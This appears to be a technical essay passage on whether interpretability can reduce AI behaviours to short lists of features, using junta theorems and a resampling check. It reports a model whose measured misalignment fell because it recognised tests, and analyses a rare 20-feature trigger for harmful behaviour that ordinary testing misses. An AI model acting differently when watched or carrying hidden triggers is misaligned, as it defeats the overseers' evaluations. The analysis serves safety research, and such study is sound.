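Several researchers now doubt that the complete list is attainable. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the internal computations of networks, announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. The team writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that even near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach, although more time and investment might achieve it. Neel Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team now aims to make progress on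 tasks that researchers can test on today's models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* presents features for deception, power seeking and unsafe code in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, but no evidence that any of them is useful for safety. A satisfactory analysis would probably also need to cover the circuits, or computations, in which these features take part. *Critiques of Interpretability* objects that risk often comes from high-level behaviours rather than individual features.

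### The argument and its assumptions

Let $f$ be 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. Friedgut's theorem of 1998 provides a short list under five assumptions:

- Each feature is either on or off.
- The features are independent, and each is on half of the time.
- The behaviour either occurs or does not occur.
- Its total influence $I$ is small and does not grow with the number of features.
- The list may give the wrong answer on a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.

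The behaviour is then $\varepsilon$-close to a function of at most $2^{CI/\varepsilon}$ features, however many features the network has. The learned features of a language model clearly violate the first two assumptions, and the other three are doubtful. Weaker theorems still hold in most cases, but few of them give one fixed list of features.

### Features with strengths

The features found by a sparse autoencoder are not Boolean, because their strengths can be any non-negative number. Ma and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the strengths at their values in a given prompt, so their measurements apply only to that prompt. One could instead count a feature as on whenever its strength is above zero, but then two inputs with the same features on can lead to different behaviour, so $f$ is no longer a function of the on/off features.

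Bouyrie's theorem gives a fixed list for features with continuous values if their total geometric influence is low and their distribution satisfies a hypercontractive inequality. Hatami's theorem also covers features with continuous values if they are independent, but its list changes from one input to the next.

A more serious problem is that an autoencoder reconstructs activations only approximately, and no feature accounts for the error. DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* leaves open how small this error would have to be and what a small but non-zero error means. For a junta theorem, the error is another input, and if a behaviour depends on it, no list of features is sufficient, however long.

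It is also unclear which directions to count as features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists the lack of solid theoretical foundations for current methods of decomposing a network as an open problem. Total influence depends on which features are chosen, as the random mixtures in Ma and colleagues' experiment showed, so a behaviour may have a short list in one collection of features and none in another.

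### Rare and dependent features

Learned features are off on most inputs. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) gives the example that language models store information about people whose names appear less than once in a million tokens. This rarity also makes superposition possible. A million features in a few thousand dimensions have overlapping directions, so a network can represent them only if few are on at the same time.

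When independent features are rarely on, a behaviour can have low influence without being close to a junta. The OR of rare events is an example. Liu and Meng's theorem still provides a list of short reasons for the behaviour, though there may be millions of them. The theorem requires that switching a feature on never stops the behaviour. If the behaviour is compliance, a feature that makes the model refuse a request violates this condition.

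The rarity of active features alone gives a different kind of short list, one that changes with the input. If about 100 of a model's million features are on for a typical input, those 100 determine the whole input, so every behaviour, however complicated, depends on about 100 features at a time. Hatami's theorem adds nothing to this in practice because its bound is much larger than 100.

Such a list explains one output at a time, as do current tools for tracing a model's computations. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, explain that attribution graphs show why a model behaves as it does on a specific example. They consider interference weights a central obstacle to a more general account. These weights connect features because of superposition, not because the connection is useful. If numerous, they could give many features a tiny influence each.

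Learned features also depend on each other. If a feature for Paris is on only when a feature for cities is on, then switching off only the cities feature produces a combination that never occurs. Koehler and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues, allow some dependence, but they limit how much a single switch can change the probability of an input, which excludes cases like this one. Even where their theorems apply, the theorems do not show that the features outside a short list are negligible.

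### Probabilities as outputs

A language model produces probabilities, so its tendency to show a behaviour is a number between 0 and 1. A real-valued function can have low total influence even if no small junta approximates it, and the clipped sum is an example. Thresholding the output gives a yes/no behaviour but can raise the total influence. For the clipped sum of a million fair features, thresholding at zero gives majority and raises the total influence from below 1 to about 800.

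Turturean's theorem covers bounded polynomials of low degree, but it leads to a separate short list of features for each input, not a single fixed list. A trained network is also unlikely to be exactly such a polynomial, and smoothed majority shows that being extremely close to one is not enough.

### The size of the total influence

The total influence of a complete collection of features is still unknown because Ma and colleagues varied only 16 features at a time. For a million features and an error of 5%, Friedgut's bound would be useful only if the total influence were below about 1, even with $C=1$.

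Better-aligned models appear to spread refusal over more features that each contribute less, so removing any one of them has less effect. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026), the search for safety features in Qwen3-8B starts from the 35,831 features that are active on at least one prompt. A filter reduces them to 50 candidates in under a minute, and 42 of these pass a causal test. For the smaller model Gemma-2-2B, 47 of 50 pass.

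Suppose a network decided whether to refuse by a majority vote of 51 fair features. Each feature would have influence 0.11, and the total influence would be 5.7. With 5,001 features, each would have influence 0.011, but the total would be 56. The larger system would look simpler to someone studying one feature at a time, although it depends on about a hundred times as many features.

If the total influence is large, Bourgain's tail theorem may still give a fixed list of features. Kelman and colleagues' theorem gives only a list of combinations of features, which together may involve much of the collection.

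### Checking a list by re-drawing the other features

A proposed list can be tested without any junta theorem. Let $J$ be the list. Take a random input, keep the features in $J$, re-draw all the others together and record whether the behaviour changes. Let $R$ be the probability of a change, and let $D$ be the error of the best rule that uses only the features in $J$. Then

$$D\;\leq\;R\;\leq\;2D.$$

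To prove this, fix the features in $J$ and let $p$ be the probability that the behaviour occurs when the others are random. The best rule is the majority rule, which errs with probability $\min(p,1-p)$. Two independent draws of the other features give different outcomes with probability

$$2p(1-p)=2\min(p,1-p)\max(p,1-p).$$

The larger of $p$ and $1-p$ is between $\tfrac12$ and 1, so this probability is at least $\min(p,1-p)$ and at most twice that. Averaging over the features in $J$ completes the proof.

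The left inequality shows that a list with a low rate of change is good enough, and the right inequality shows that a good list cannot have a high rate. For fair bits, $R$ is half the Fourier weight on sets not contained in $J$, and the left inequality is the familiar bound on the error of the majority rule. The argument requires only that the re-drawn features follow their actual distribution given the features in $J$. The features need not be fair or independent, and the total influence need not be low. For a real-valued output, half the mean squared change equals the mean squared error of the best prediction from $J$.

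The check needs few trials. Seeing no change in 3,000 trials puts $R$, and with it the error of the best rule, below 0.1% with 95% confidence, because if the true rate were 0.1%, the probability of seeing no change would be $0.999^{3000}$, just under 5%. With 300 trials the limit is 1%, and with 300,000 it is 0.001%. Ten changes in 3,000 trials would still put the rate below 0.57%. These limits assume that the list was chosen without using these trials. Comparing 1,000 lists on the same trials raises the number needed without a change from 3,000 to about 9,900 for the same confidence in the best list.

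Adding up single influences is much less informative. If a million features outside the list have influence $10^{-6}$ each, the sum is 1 and the resulting bound on the error is 50%, which any function satisfies. Two functions of fair bits show that the truth can lie at either extreme:

- In the address function with 20 address bits, each of the 1,048,576 data bits has influence $2^{-20}$, about one in a million.
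- In the rare-parity function with 20 gate bits and 1,048,576 parity bits, each parity bit also has influence $2^{-20}$.

In both cases the million influences add up to 1. But re-drawing all the data bits changes the output of the address function half of the time, whereas re-drawing all the parity bits changes the output of the rare-parity function only about once in two million trials. A few joint trials are therefore enough to tell the two functions apart, while measuring one feature at a time cannot do so at any precision. Showing that each of a million features has influence below 0.1% also takes three billion trials, at 3,000 per feature, and the resulting upper limits add up to 1,000.

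In a real network, it is difficult to re-draw the other features realistically. If they depend on the features in $J$, this requires pairs of natural inputs that agree on $J$ and are otherwise unrelated. Setting the other features by coin toss is easier, but it produces activations that never occur in use, and the network's behaviour on those may be irrelevant.

The result also holds only for the kind of input used in the trials. For example, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured misalignment had unexpectedly dropped to 0% in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, and that the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. If a feature like this is on in every test, redrawing its value from other tests never switches it off, so the check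 cannot show that the behaviour depends on it.

Bao and colleagues also survey tests for whether any list of $k$ features is enough to determine the function's output, without proposing a particular list. The number of evaluations need not depend on the total number of features. Some of these tests work when the input distribution is unknown, and others accept functions that are only close to a junta. Passing such a test does not by itself reveal which features belong on the list.

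### A trigger with 20 features

The assumption that rare errors are acceptable fails for behaviours that are both rare and dangerous. Suppose a model does something harmful only when 20 particular features are all on, and each feature is independently on with probability 1/2. This behaviour is the AND of 20 bits, and its total influence is about $4\times10^{-5}$. The constant answer "never" is wrong on only one input in 1,048,576. The behaviour meets every assumption of Friedgut's theorem, but an empty list of features satisfies the theorem's conclusion.

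The empty list also passes the joint-resampling check. Re-drawing all the features changes the behaviour in about two of every million trials, so there is a 99.4% chance of seeing no change in 3,000 trials. A 95% chance of seeing at least one change would require about 1.6 million trials.

Predicting that the behaviour never occurs is correct for almost every input, but dangerous to rely on. A service that receives 100 million such inputs a day would show the behaviour about 95 times a day, and an attacker who knows the trigger could produce it every time. If each of the 20 features is present less than half the time, ordinary testing is even less likely to reveal the behaviour. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* raises the same problem for circuits, since researchers who find no deceptive circuit cannot easily show that they didn't miss one.

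One remedy is to measure the error relative to how often the behaviour occurs. The answer "never" then has an error of 100%. For fair bits, Keller and Lifshitz's theorem uses this stricter measure and gives a list of combinations that trigger the behaviour. Here that list could be the single AND. Bao and colleagues mention recent work on junta tests with relative error.

A single example of the behaviour would also make the search for its features much faster. Starting from an input where all 20 features are on, one can switch off larger and larger groups of features until the behaviour stops. A binary search for that point finds one of the 20 in about 20 runs, even among a million features, and repeating it finds all of them in about 400 runs. But finding the first example by trying random inputs takes about a million attempts on average.

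### What a short list is worth

Even if a behaviour depends on only 30 features, its table has about a billion rows. A computer that runs the network 1,000 times per second could fill the table in 12 days, but a person reading one row per second would need 34 years to read it. With 40 features, the computer would need 35 years to fill it. The joint-resampling check, by comparison, takes 6,000 runs for 3,000 trials. It establishes that an accurate rule on the listed features exists, but it doesn't identify the rule.

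A complete table, where feasible, can provide a strong guarantee. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a method that evaluates a network on every point of a discretised input space, compares each output with a formal specification, and stores and corrects every discrepancy. A table over 30 features would be weaker because each row stands for many inputs, and the other features may still change the outcome on some of them. There is also no formal specification of deception to compare its billion rows against.

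Every behaviour needs its own list as well. If 1,000 behaviours depend on 30 features each and the lists do not overlap, the combined list has 30,000 entries, which is most of the 35,831 active features in the Qwen3-8B experiment. If each description is wrong on 0.1% of inputs, and the errors fall on different inputs, then every input may have an error in one of the 1,000 descriptions. To keep the combined error at 0.1% by limiting each description separately, each could be wrong on at most one input in a million. Checking this would take about three million trials per behaviour, even without a correction for testing so many behaviours.

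Checking the combined list takes much less computation. Each trial keeps all 30,000 features fixed, re-draws the rest and records whether any of the 1,000 behaviours changes. If none changes in 3,000 trials, we can be 95% confident that the fraction of inputs on which at least one behaviour changes is below 0.1%. But the combined list is nearly as long as the one it was supposed to shorten, and a table over 30,000 features would be too large to build.

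Both methods require someone to specify the behaviours in advance. A junta theorem applies to a given function $f$, so it cannot shorten the list of features for a danger that nobody has defined. Enumerative safety was attractive partly because it was supposed to cover such dangers. Covering them would still require the complete collection of features and an account of how they combine.

### The case for simpler networks

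The best argument that a low-influence behaviour would reduce to a short list of features is that the theorems describe the worst case among all Boolean functions. The address function needs a million variables because its designer made every data bit matter at a different address. Nothing suggests that training usually produces such functions. Transformers tend to learn functions of low total influence in small Boolean tasks. In the token measurements by Haris and colleagues, a few positions had far more influence than the rest.

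The rule that determines the behaviour from the listed features may also be simple. In most of the experiments by Ma and colleagues, a sum of separate feature effects predicted the behaviour well. A sum over 30 features has 31 coefficients, including the constant, which a person can read in a minute, while a truth table over the same features has about a billion rows. If a behaviour is a threshold on such a sum, the halfspace results of Diakonikolas and colleagues also replace the exponential bound on the list's length with a polynomial one, although they assume fair bits and a strict limit on noise sensitivity.

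Results with short lists of features have been mixed. The DeepMind team expected a classifier built from a few autoencoder features to generalise better to unfamiliar inputs than other classifiers, but this was largely wrong, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A small set of features can thus suffice for one distribution of inputs and fail on another.

The refusal experiments in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* are more encouraging, since a quick filter found dozens of features with a real effect among tens of thousands. However, testing each candidate causally shows that the listed features matter but doesn't rule out effects from the others. Keeping the 50 candidates in Qwen3-8B and re-drawing the other 35,781 together would show whether the list is sufficient.
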